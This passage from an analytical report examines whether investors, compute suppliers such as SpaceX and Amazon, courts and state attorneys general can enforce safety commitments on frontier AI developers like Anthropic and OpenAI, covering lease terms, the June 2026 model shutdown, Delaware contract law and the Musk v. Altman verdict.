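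Companies that sell chips or cloud services have further reasons. If Amazon pays Anthropic as capacity grows, the money arrives when Anthropic needs to pay for that capacity, much of which it buys from Amazon. Amazon also planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, GeekWire reported, so it may have wanted the option to spread out its payments to OpenAI.

None of these reasons requires an investor to be hostile to safety. Developers can reply that sound finances help them to be careful. A company with two months' cash can't easily delay its main product by three months, and more money would let it pay for outside tests, researchers and the computing power those researchers need. When it raised $65 billion in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) first among the expected uses of the money, followed by more computing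 power and the expansion of its products and partnerships.

Anthropic has enough money to be cautious for a while, because the conditional funding that Google and Amazon may still have to pay equals only about a quarter of the cash and investments Anthropic held in June. But Mowshowitz thinks the company's registration statement plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The May announcement also did not commit any particular share of the money to safety research.

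The argument from sound finances is a good reason to want developers to have money, but a weaker reason to fund them only when they meet commercial targets. A revenue condition withholds funding from a developer whose sales are too low, even if sales are low because the developer delayed a dangerous model.

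## Can a compute supplier stop a developer?

A supplier that withdraws its chips could stop a developer from running its models at all, whereas an investor who withholds a payment leaves the developer with the money it already has. No supplier is known to have cut off a frontier developer for safety reasons, but Elon Musk has said that SpaceX, which he runs, might do so. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his concerns about Anthropic's models to the US government.

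### Musk's condition

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk's AI business had built the data centre to train its own model, Grok. Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold, but in early 2026 they were growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Anthropic was short of chips, while SpaceX had more at Colossus 1 than Grok's users needed.

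Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, wrote on X that he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed. He added that SpaceX would rent chips to companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

It is unclear whether the contract gives SpaceX this right. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the companies' press release did not mention it. SpaceX also argued that it didn't have to file the contract because it did not depend on the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), its lawyers made this case to SEC staff in a letter of 1 June, partly on the grounds that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The ordinary exit right therefore helped SpaceX keep private the text that would show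 whether a safety right exists. Rijo lists no SpaceX agreement among Anthropic's exhibits either.

If the contract contains the condition, its trigger is very vague. "Harm humanity" might cover large job losses or a cyberattack that a criminal carried out with Claude, or it might cover only a catastrophe. Courts can find terms like this hard to apply. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic.

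Musk is a poor choice of judge because his company sells a competing model. His opinion of Anthropic had also changed completely in three months. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the wording of the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". Even so, Munster gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years.

### How soon could either side leave?

Published accounts of the exit terms differ, and the terms themselves later changed.

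| Account | Rent | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's public filing, 20 May | $1.25bn a month through May 2029, less in the first two months | 90 days after notice |
| Musk's posts, late May | Not given | A 180-day lease, then 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25bn a month through May 2029 | Three months fixed, then 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic's filing, 26 October | About $3.1bn a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December | Fixed until January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice |

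Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* noted that the May filing had not mentioned a six-month lease. The six months probably come from the terms in the June prospectus, since three fixed months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. But Musk said the notice period came after the 180 days, which would make the shortest possible lease about nine months.

The distinction mattered to investors in SpaceX, which was about to list its shares. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* calculated that three years of rent would total $45 billion, and six months' rent at most $7.5 billion.

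Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short lease term because "if compute gets super tight", it might need the chips back. He did not give safety as a reason. He said the price might go up, go down or stay the same at renewal, or the lease "may end", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

### Does an ordinary exit right make the safety condition unnecessary?

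Once the fixed period is over, SpaceX can end the lease without giving a reason. If Musk became worried about Anthropic's models, he could then give notice without having to prove that Claude harmed anyone or argue about what "harm" means.

A safety condition would still matter in an emergency or during a fixed period. Suppose SpaceX had concluded in mid-November 2026 that a Claude model was helping people attack power grids. Under the October terms, it couldn't give notice on either agreement until January, so Anthropic could have used the chips until at least early April. A right to reclaim the chips immediately would have let SpaceX cut off that use more than four months sooner. But the same right would let a competitor shut down part of Anthropic's service without notice, on its own judgement.

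A supplier's right to leave without a reason also gives a developer little guidance. If Anthropic knew that SpaceX would leave over a failed security test, it could make sure it passed. But being more careful would not protect Anthropic's supply if SpaceX might leave because it wanted the chips for Grok. A well-drafted safety condition could therefore influence a developer's conduct in a way that an ordinary exit right does not, even if the supplier never used either.

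### What happened after 180 days

The 180 days ended in early November, and neither company left. They had already amended the agreements to raise the rent to almost two and a half times the June rate and postpone the earliest exit date.

Speculation began within days that the relationship would end in 2027. 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026) reported that Anthropic's executives had told financial analysts they would not extend the contracts past the middle of that year. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take all the capacity back, but he suspected the opposite would happen. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX might give notice itself and rent the chips to others for two or three times the price.

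Everyone involved discussed the exit right in terms of price and supply. SpaceX may also need the chips less over time. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, and Musk expected to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

### Amazon and the June shutdown

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model it had held back from wide release because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 came with extra cybersecurity safeguards. Within the week, Anthropic switched off both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 worldwide.

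Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) covers events up to 14 June. A person familiar with the matter said that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among several technology leaders who raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week. On Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model.

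Anthropic said the order was an export control, a restriction on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. It said officials believed someone had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only "minor" security flaws, which other public models could also find. But it disabled both models for everyone, perhaps because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality.

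Amazon didn't confirm that Jassy had spoken to officials about Anthropic. A spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud companies for advice about security risks, and that Amazon doesn't disclose those conversations. The Commerce Department bureau that oversees export controls didn't immediately comment. The only public explanation of the government's reasons therefore came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem sound small.

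Jimmy Goodrich, an expert at the University of California, said the order was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from working on the models. The Information, which first reported Jassy's concerns, cited an official who thought the government would probably not impose similar restrictions on other AI companies.

Both models were still switched off when that weekend's reports appeared. The shutdown did not end Anthropic's sales of such models; it released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. It is less clear when the government relaxed the order or what Anthropic had to change first.

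#### Influence through the government

Amazon's contracts with Anthropic played no known part in the shutdown. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and no published term lets Amazon recall a model. Amazon might have been able to remove Fable 5 from its own cloud, but customers could still have used the model through Anthropic or another cloud company. The government's order applied to Anthropic wherever it sold the model.

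The effect of Jassy's warning is uncertain. The timing is consistent with it having had one, but the report relies on one unnamed person, other executives had also raised concerns, and officials may have had their own evidence. Amazon's motives were also mixed, because it competes with Anthropic and backs OpenAI but would lose money if Claude were shut down. That likely loss makes a sincere security concern more plausible, though it doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

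The episode suggests that a compute partner's inside knowledge of a developer's models may be more useful for safety than its contractual rights. But a private conversation with officials protects a developer much less than a good contract, which can define the problem, require written notice and allow time for repairs. Anthropic is not known to have had a chance to answer Amazon's concerns before the order arrived.

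It was also the closest thing so far to a test of Musk's condition. A month after he wrote about reclaiming the chips, the US government treated Anthropic's two newest models as a threat to national security. SpaceX isn't known to have threatened to end the lease, and by October it had agreed to supply more capacity. A security flaw is not the same as harm to humanity, so doing nothing would have been consistent with Musk's condition. But his inaction gives Anthropic little reason to expect SpaceX to act on anything short of a disaster.

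### What limits a supplier's power

#### Other suppliers

Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so none of them could shut it down alone. If one withdrew, Anthropic would have less capacity but would still decide how to use the rest. It could keep a dangerous new model running and remove an older, safer one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised usage limits for some customers when it first gained access to Colossus 1. If it lost that access, it would probably start by lowering the limits again.

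Suppliers could have more effect if they acted together. But they compete with one another, and a competition authority might object if they agreed to cut off a customer that was also a rival.

Having several suppliers helps a developer only if they have spare capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the dates in Anthropic's amended filing. SpaceX could withdraw the first part of its capacity in early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Anthropic has another $213.8 billion of computing arrangements that depend on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or that can be terminated. It expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027.

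SpaceX may therefore have unusual power over Anthropic in the spring of 2027. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's fixed commitments to longer-term suppliers were $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026. It may buy more from those suppliers than it has to, so these figures don't give SpaceX's exact share. But replacing SpaceX's capacity within 90 days would be difficult.

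#### The end of Azure's exclusivity

Microsoft once had much more leverage over OpenAI because it was the company's exclusive cloud provider. It could in principle have stopped both training and sales by withholding capacity, if the contract allowed it. Microsoft isn't known to have threatened to do this over safety, and it gave up its exclusivity in stages.

In January 2025, Microsoft first let OpenAI buy some computing capacity from other suppliers, and that summer OpenAI agreed to use Google's cloud as well. In February 2026, OpenAI announced plans to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

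The April 2026 amendment lets OpenAI sell through any cloud, but its products must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft is unable or unwilling to supply what they need. The companies were probably thinking of shortages and technical requirements when they agreed to this exception. But if Microsoft refused to host a model because it considered the model unsafe, OpenAI could presumably argue that Microsoft was "unwilling" and launch the model on Amazon's cloud instead.

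OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for compute weakened a possible safety check, but it also protected OpenAI from a partner that might have used the same leverage to win better commercial terms. All the known uses of Microsoft's leverage were commercial, so OpenAI had good reason to want other suppliers.

#### Lost revenue

Suppliers also lose money when they cut off a large customer. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by late November, SpaceX earned more than half its revenue from renting computing power to the two companies.

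SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. If so, it would lose little by ending the lease. Finding another customer would probably be easier than using Colossus 1 for its own models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX has more leverage in a chip shortage, when it could find another customer but Anthropic would struggle to find another supplier, and Anthropic has more in a glut.

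Microsoft would find it harder to replace OpenAI. Around the end of 2025, customers had committed to buy $625 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of that, or about $281 billion. Refusing to serve OpenAI could put much of this revenue at risk and might worry other customers who depend on Azure.

### Commitments that make delay expensive

Compute contracts put pressure on a developer even when nobody threatens to withdraw chips, because the developer needs growing revenue to pay for the capacity it has promised to buy. Anthropic's commitments to longer-term suppliers rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that have not yet started.

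Capacity can also depend directly on commercial success. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* summarises an April 2026 Broadcom filing and reports that Anthropic can use about 3.5 gigawatts of additional TPU capacity from 2027 only if its business continues to perform well. The filing itself would be better evidence. If the summary is accurate, this condition on a frontier developer's computing supply rewards sales.

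#### The cost of a three-month delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model at the end of 2026 but finds a serious problem in testing, and the board delays the launch until the end of March 2027. Anthropic still has to pay two groups of bills during the delay.

- **SpaceX:** three months at $3.1 billion, or $9.3 billion. Even if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could in January, it would have to pay for the next 90 days.
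- **Longer-term suppliers:** a quarter of the $29.2 billion due in 2027, or $7.3 billion.

The total is $16.6 billion, or about $184 million a day. The daily figure is rough because the longer-term payments may not be spread evenly over the year.

Anthropic would owe these bills even if it launched on time, so the delay costs it only revenue, but the contracts prevent it from cutting costs to offset that loss. Suppose (with invented figures) that the new model would have earned $6 billion in those three months and used a third of the capacity. If Anthropic paid only for the computing it used, waiting would save it about $5.5 billion, reducing the cost of the delay to about $500 million. Under fixed contracts, waiting saves nothing, so the delay costs the full $6 billion.

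That overstates the loss if Anthropic can use the chips for something else, such as selling more access to its existing models or running more safety tests on the new one. If the extra sales of older models brought in $2 billion, the delay would cost $4 billion. Anthropic could also afford it, since its cash and investments in June were nearly eight times the quarter's bills. A developer with $10 billion in the bank and the same commitments would run out of money in under two months without other income.

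#### Paying rent with Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's notes can cover about a third of Anthropic's chip rent, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash. The notes could make a delay easier at first but more expensive later, because Anthropic would keep more cash during the delay but owe Broadcom more.

The five-year, $125.2 billion lease comes to about $6.3 billion a quarter if the payments are even. If Anthropic paid one quarter's rent with notes and settled the debt after five years, it would owe about $9.8 billion at the normal 9% rate and about $11.9 billion at the 13% breach rate, a difference of about $2.1 billion.

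KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that the defaults that could make much of Anthropic's lease debt due at once could also limit its use of the notes to pay that debt, when it most needed them. A careful developer with plenty of cash could get through a delay without defaulting, but one whose revenue fell sharply during a long pause could face a demand for years of rent at once. Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026, and might have to add more.

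Broadcom has strong reasons to keep the chips running too. KSL reports that Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom is supporting the chips' resale value up to the amount of the loans that rank first for repayment. If Anthropic stopped using the chips and paying rent, Broadcom could lose a customer and owe the lenders money.

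## Who could enforce a safety clause in court?

Usually only the companies that signed an investment or partnership contract could sue to enforce its safety clause, and they have strong reasons not to. A supplier can switch off its chips without going to court, but a company that wants another to keep a promise may eventually have to sue. No court is known to have ruled on a safety term in a frontier developer's investment or cloud contract.

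To enforce a safety clause in court, a claimant needs a promise definite enough to enforce, the right to sue over it, proof of a breach and a worthwhile remedy, and must sue in time. Amazon's February 2026 letter to OpenAI, which committed Amazon to invest up to $35 billion more, is a useful test case because most of its legal terms are public. Those public terms include no safety promise, so suppose the companies had added this one: "OpenAI will not release a new frontier model until the tester named in Schedule 1 has certified that it has completed the tests listed there."

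### Is the promise definite enough?

Amazon and OpenAI chose Delaware law for the letter. In *Osborn v. Kemp* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a valid contract needs an intention to be bound, sufficiently definite terms and an exchange of something of legal value. Under section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, terms are definite enough only if a court can tell from them whether someone has broken the promise and what remedy would be appropriate.

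The imagined covenant passes this test fairly easily, because a judge could check whether OpenAI had a certificate on the day it released the model. The companies might still argue about whether something like Microsoft's small trial of GPT-4 in India counts as a release, but courts routinely settle such disputes.

The "appropriate safety guardrails" language in the October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft would be harder to enforce, but not impossible. Business contracts often use loose standards. Amazon's letter, for example, required OpenAI to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet certain conditions, and a court can judge such efforts partly by what similar companies do. But frontier developers don't agree on what safe practice is, so a judge would have less to compare OpenAI with. Musk's condition about AI that harms humanity would be even harder to enforce.

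If a judge found the safety covenant too vague to enforce, then under section 8.7 of the letter it would be removed, or the court would rewrite it as far as the law allows, and the rest of the deal would stay in force. OpenAI could therefore escape the covenant and still receive the $35 billion.

### Who has the right to sue?

Amazon could sue, because OpenAI made the promise to Amazon. Someone who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it too, as a third-party beneficiary. Delaware's Court of Chancery said in *Madison Realty Partners 7 v. AG ISA* (2001) that such a person must show the signatories meant to benefit them, either as a gift or to meet an existing obligation, and that this was a material part of the contract's purpose.

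A promise to test models before release is arguably meant to protect the public, so a person harmed by an untested model might argue that they can enforce it. Section 8.8 of Amazon's letter rules this out, because the two companies agreed that the letter was solely for their benefit and that nobody else could enforce any part of it.

Courts enforce such terms. When Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter, a Twitter shareholder asked the Court of Chancery to make him complete the purchase. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2022), the court dismissed the request because the merger agreement did not give shareholders the right to demand this. The shareholder would have been paid directly if the sale went through, so he had a much closer connection to that contract than a member of the public would have to Amazon's letter.

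| Who | Could they act if OpenAI broke the imagined covenant? |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes |
| An Amazon subsidiary | Yes, if Amazon transferred its rights to it |
| The OpenAI Foundation | Not under the letter, but it could replace OpenAI's directors |
| Microsoft, SoftBank or Nvidia | No, unless their own contracts contain a similar promise |
| The named tester | Not under the letter, but it could refuse to issue a certificate |
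| An OpenAI employee who knew about the breach | No, but they could tell Amazon |
| A person harmed by the model | Not under the letter, but they might sue OpenAI under ordinary injury law |
| A state attorney general | Not under the letter, but they could enforce promises OpenAI made to them |

Deleting section 8.8 wouldn't be enough to protect the public, because section 8.4 lets Amazon and OpenAI amend or waive any term if both agree in writing. A waiver can cover a breach that has already happened. Under section 311 of the Restatement, the signatories can normally change or cancel a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary relies on them, sues, or accepts them at a signatory's request. Most members of the public wouldn't have known about the covenant, so few would have relied on it.

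Shareholders have a separate route through company law. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares sue over whether its directors balanced profit against its public purpose. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, as Anthropic's have since November 2026, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. But such a suit would challenge the directors' judgement, which the law largely protects, rather than enforce the covenant.

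### Can Amazon prove a breach?

Amazon would first have to find out about the breach. Under the imagined covenant, it could ask to see the certificate, which is much easier than proving that a model was dangerous. The breach would be harder to detect if OpenAI had a certificate but had given the tester an older or weaker version of the model. Once a case was under way, Amazon could demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, but it would need some evidence to start one.

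The visible text gives Amazon no right to inspect OpenAI's safety tests. The nearest thing to one was a requirement that OpenAI certify, before Amazon bought more shares, that it had kept its promises in all material respects. OpenAI could have argued that one missed test was not material. It could also have argued that the certificate didn't cover a promise meant to protect the public, because it covered only promises made "for the benefit of the Holder", meaning Amazon. Amazon had bought all the shares by July 2026, so OpenAI no longer has to sign these certificates.

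### What could a court order?

A court could order OpenAI to pay damages or to keep its promise (specific performance). Specific performance is hard to get because, under *Osborn v. Kemp*, the plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that money would not be an adequate remedy and that fairness favours the order.

Section 4 of Amazon's letter makes it easier for either company to get a court order against the other. The companies agreed that a breach would cause irreparable damage, and gave up the right to argue that a court order would be inappropriate. Neither has to put up money as security before getting one. Delaware judges usually give weight to terms like these, though they can still refuse an order that seems unfair.

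The order would be most useful before a release. If Amazon learned on Monday that OpenAI planned to launch an uncertified model on Friday, it could ask the Court of Chancery for an emergency order to stop the launch. After a launch, a judge could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own service. But no order could recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

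Damages are a poor remedy for breach of a safety clause because they normally compensate the plaintiff only for its own loss. Suppose criminals used the untested model to shut down a hospital's computers, and OpenAI's value didn't change. Amazon would have lost nothing and could claim almost nothing. If the early launch made OpenAI more valuable, Amazon would have gained from the breach.

Section 4 also caps the money either company can recover at $35 billion minus whatever Amazon has paid under the letter by the date of the breach. The table shows a hypothetical bad launch that cuts the value of Amazon's OpenAI shares by 5%, with the shares valued at what Amazon paid for them, including the first $15 billion.

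| Paid under the letter | Amazon's shares | Loss from a 5% fall | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15bn | $0.75bn | $35bn |
| $20bn | $35bn | $1.75bn | $15bn |
| $35bn | $50bn | $2.5bn | $0 |

Amazon can therefore recover the least when it has the most to lose, and if it made its later payments under the letter, the cap is now zero. The cap doesn't apply to intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, which might include knowingly releasing an uncertified model, and it doesn't limit court orders. Such a cap makes sense in a contract to exchange money for shares, since little could go wrong after the exchange. But a safety promise would need to last much longer, so the companies would have to give it a different remedy.

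### Is the claim in time?

Delaware normally allows three years to sue over a broken contract, under section 8106 of title 10 of its code. The three years usually start at the breach, even if nobody has noticed it. Companies can choose a period of up to 20 years in a contract worth at least $100,000, but the visible text of Amazon's letter doesn't specify one.

Three years may be too short a time to sue over a safety breach. If OpenAI skipped a required test in January 2027 and the model first caused obvious harm in 2031, Amazon would probably be too late to sue unless OpenAI had hidden the breach.

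### What the court decided in Musk v. Altman

A time limit also decided the biggest lawsuit so far over a frontier developer's founding promises. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and sued in California in August 2024. He argued that his gifts created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for their intended purpose, and that its leaders breached this trust by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business.

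After an early ruling, Lovely pointed out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that Musk had no written contract or gift agreement. Musk initially claimed that OpenAI had broken an implied contract, but he dropped that claim in October 2025. This also ended his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract, according to the January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The trial was therefore not a contract case, although it revealed a great deal about OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft.

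Charity law gave Musk a way around the obstacle that section 8.8 would pose to an outsider. OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no right to enforce any trust. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, disagreed, ruling that under California law a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue over it. But she left it to the trial to determine whether Musk had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that OpenAI still maintained, in a brief filed during the trial, that no trust existed.

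#### The claim against Microsoft

Musk also claimed that Microsoft had aided the breach. He had to show that Microsoft knew OpenAI's leaders were breaking a duty and gave them substantial help. The judge found enough evidence of Microsoft's knowledge for a trial. In a 2018 email, Kevin Scott had wondered whether the "big OpenAI donors" knew about OpenAI's commercial plans.

Microsoft's lawyer told The American Lawyer (2026) that the company had been "a responsible partner" and knew of no conditions attached to Musk's gifts. Microsoft could also point to its contracts of 2019, 2021 and 2023, in which OpenAI stated that the deals would not break its obligations to anyone else. An investor can use such a statement in its defense if someone later accuses it of helping a developer break a promise. The judge accepted OpenAI's statements as evidence for Microsoft but not as a complete answer to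 the accusation.

#### Too late

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. According to Fortune (2026), that left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, although other reports count the claim against Microsoft as a third. The two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense).

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Questions about time limits came first on the verdict form, an order both sides had agreed to, according to The Ringer (2026). The American Bazaar (2026) gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the trust claim, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

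Musk said OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he did not realise this until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced in January 2023. But the court's earlier order lists several signs that he could have known sooner. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk himself wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

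The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether Microsoft helped. The jury also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved unfairly by trying to hire away its staff for a competitor. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", but time limits have a purpose, since investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI while he waited.

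The court did not rule on safety either. Law360 reports that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about it and would not let lawyers answer jurors' questions on the subject. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

#### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, expected to ask for permission to appeal before the court dealt with the rest of the lawsuit. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the time limit had depended on a question of fact. The unusual use of an advisory jury might complicate the appeal.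 A law professor told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. No appeal ruling is known.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI still includes claims that the company's alliance with Microsoft breaks competition law. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the judge appointed a mediator to help the two sides settle these and any other unresolved claims. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, report that a later order might lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, although the judge has been sceptical. An outsider can use competition law to challenge a partnership contract, but not to make the companies keep a safety promise in it.

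An outsider who wanted to rely on one of these contracts could easily be too late to sue, as Musk was. The text of the 2019 AGI clause, for example, became public about seven years after the companies signed it. Someone who first read it then would have to argue that the time limit for suing should run from when they discovered the facts. Musk lost that argument on the facts of his case, but the law can allow it.

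### Why the companies seldom sue each other

The companies that can enforce these contracts usually depend on each other. When Microsoft thought that OpenAI's deal with Amazon might breach its own contract with OpenAI, it hinted at legal action but settled for new terms. A lawsuit that lost Microsoft even 1% of OpenAI's roughly $281 billion cloud commitment would have cost it $2.8 billion in sales and reduced the value of its stake in OpenAI.

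A lawsuit also makes private documents public. James Rubinowitz, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that although OpenAI had won against Musk, the trial had permanently exposed "the worst documentary evidence about its governance". A partner that sued over a skipped safety test would have to expose its own emails too, and those might show that it had known about the problem for months or had asked for an early launch. The companies can ask a court to keep some material confidential, but the court may refuse.

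Some companies avoid public litigation through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually confidentially. Amazon and OpenAI chose the Court of Chancery for disputes over their letter. Their collaboration agreement and most of the big cloud contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether those require arbitration. The lack of public lawsuits is therefore only weak evidence that the companies have had no serious disputes.

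Most importantly, the two sides can make a new deal, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they removed the AGI clause. Suppose finishing the tests in the imagined covenant would delay a model and cost OpenAI $1 billion, while Amazon expects to lose $100 million if OpenAI launches without finishing them. If OpenAI offers Amazon cloud business worth $300 million in extra profit for a waiver, both companies gain. Even if the launch also creates an expected $5 billion of harm to other people, the companies can agree to the waiver without considering that harm, because section 8.4 requires only their consent.

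### Can a right matter if nobody uses it in court?

A legal right can be valuable even if no one has sued to enforce it. Mnookin and Kornhauser argued in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), a study of divorce, that people negotiate according to what they think a court would do. Businesses do the same. Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his $44 billion purchase, relying on a contract term that allowed specific performance. He completed the purchase in October, before trial.

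Microsoft's right to approve OpenAI's restructuring also gave it leverage without a lawsuit, presumably in part because both companies knew a court might block a conversion that Microsoft had not approved. A safety covenant could give a partner similar leverage, and a developer might finish its tests just to avoid asking for a waiver.

How much this would protect the public depends on how much the precautions cost. In the example above, Amazon would want at least $100 million for a waiver. If finishing the tests cost OpenAI only $60 million, OpenAI would do better to finish them, and the covenant would make the launch safer without a lawsuit. If the tests cost $1 billion, OpenAI would do better to buy the waiver. An enforceable right held only by a commercial partner can therefore secure cheap precautions, but the companies are likely to bargain away expensive ones unless the partner has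 a lot to lose from an accident.

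## What do OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general add?

California and Delaware also hold safety promises from OpenAI, which OpenAI can't cancel by making a new deal with an investor. The two states obtained the promises in October 2025 in return for letting OpenAI restructure. Most of the terms protect the nonprofit foundation's power over OpenAI's commercial arm, including its power to stop a model's release. But when California sued OpenAI over safety a year later, it based its case on laws rather than those promises.

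### Why two states had a say

The people a charity exists to benefit usually can't sue to protect it, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI's founders incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware in 2015. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California also has authority because OpenAI operates there. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI cites a state law on supervising charities, including those from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

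Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The three sides then spent months working out the details.

Neither state formally approved the restructuring, but each agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. Even an objection that a court later rejected could have badly hurt OpenAI, because the delay might have made it miss SoftBank's funding deadline. California's promise, in paragraph 22 of the memorandum, also depended on OpenAI not having omitted any material facts. MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that it made several changes because of the talks and was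 better for them.

### What OpenAI promised

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions and gives the paragraph numbers in both states' documents. The table lists the concessions that matter most for safety. In it, "the company" means OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial arm.

| Subject | Term | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | 2 | 1 |
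| Mission | The company has the same mission as the foundation | 3 | 2 |
| Approval rights | The company needs the foundation's written consent for six kinds of decision | 7 | 5 |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | 8 | 6 |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the foundation's board has an approval right over safety matters and can halt releases | 9, 11 | 7, 9 |
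| Committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but may observe all its meetings | 10 | 8 |
| Separate directors | Within a year, a second director sits only on the foundation's board | 14 | 12 |
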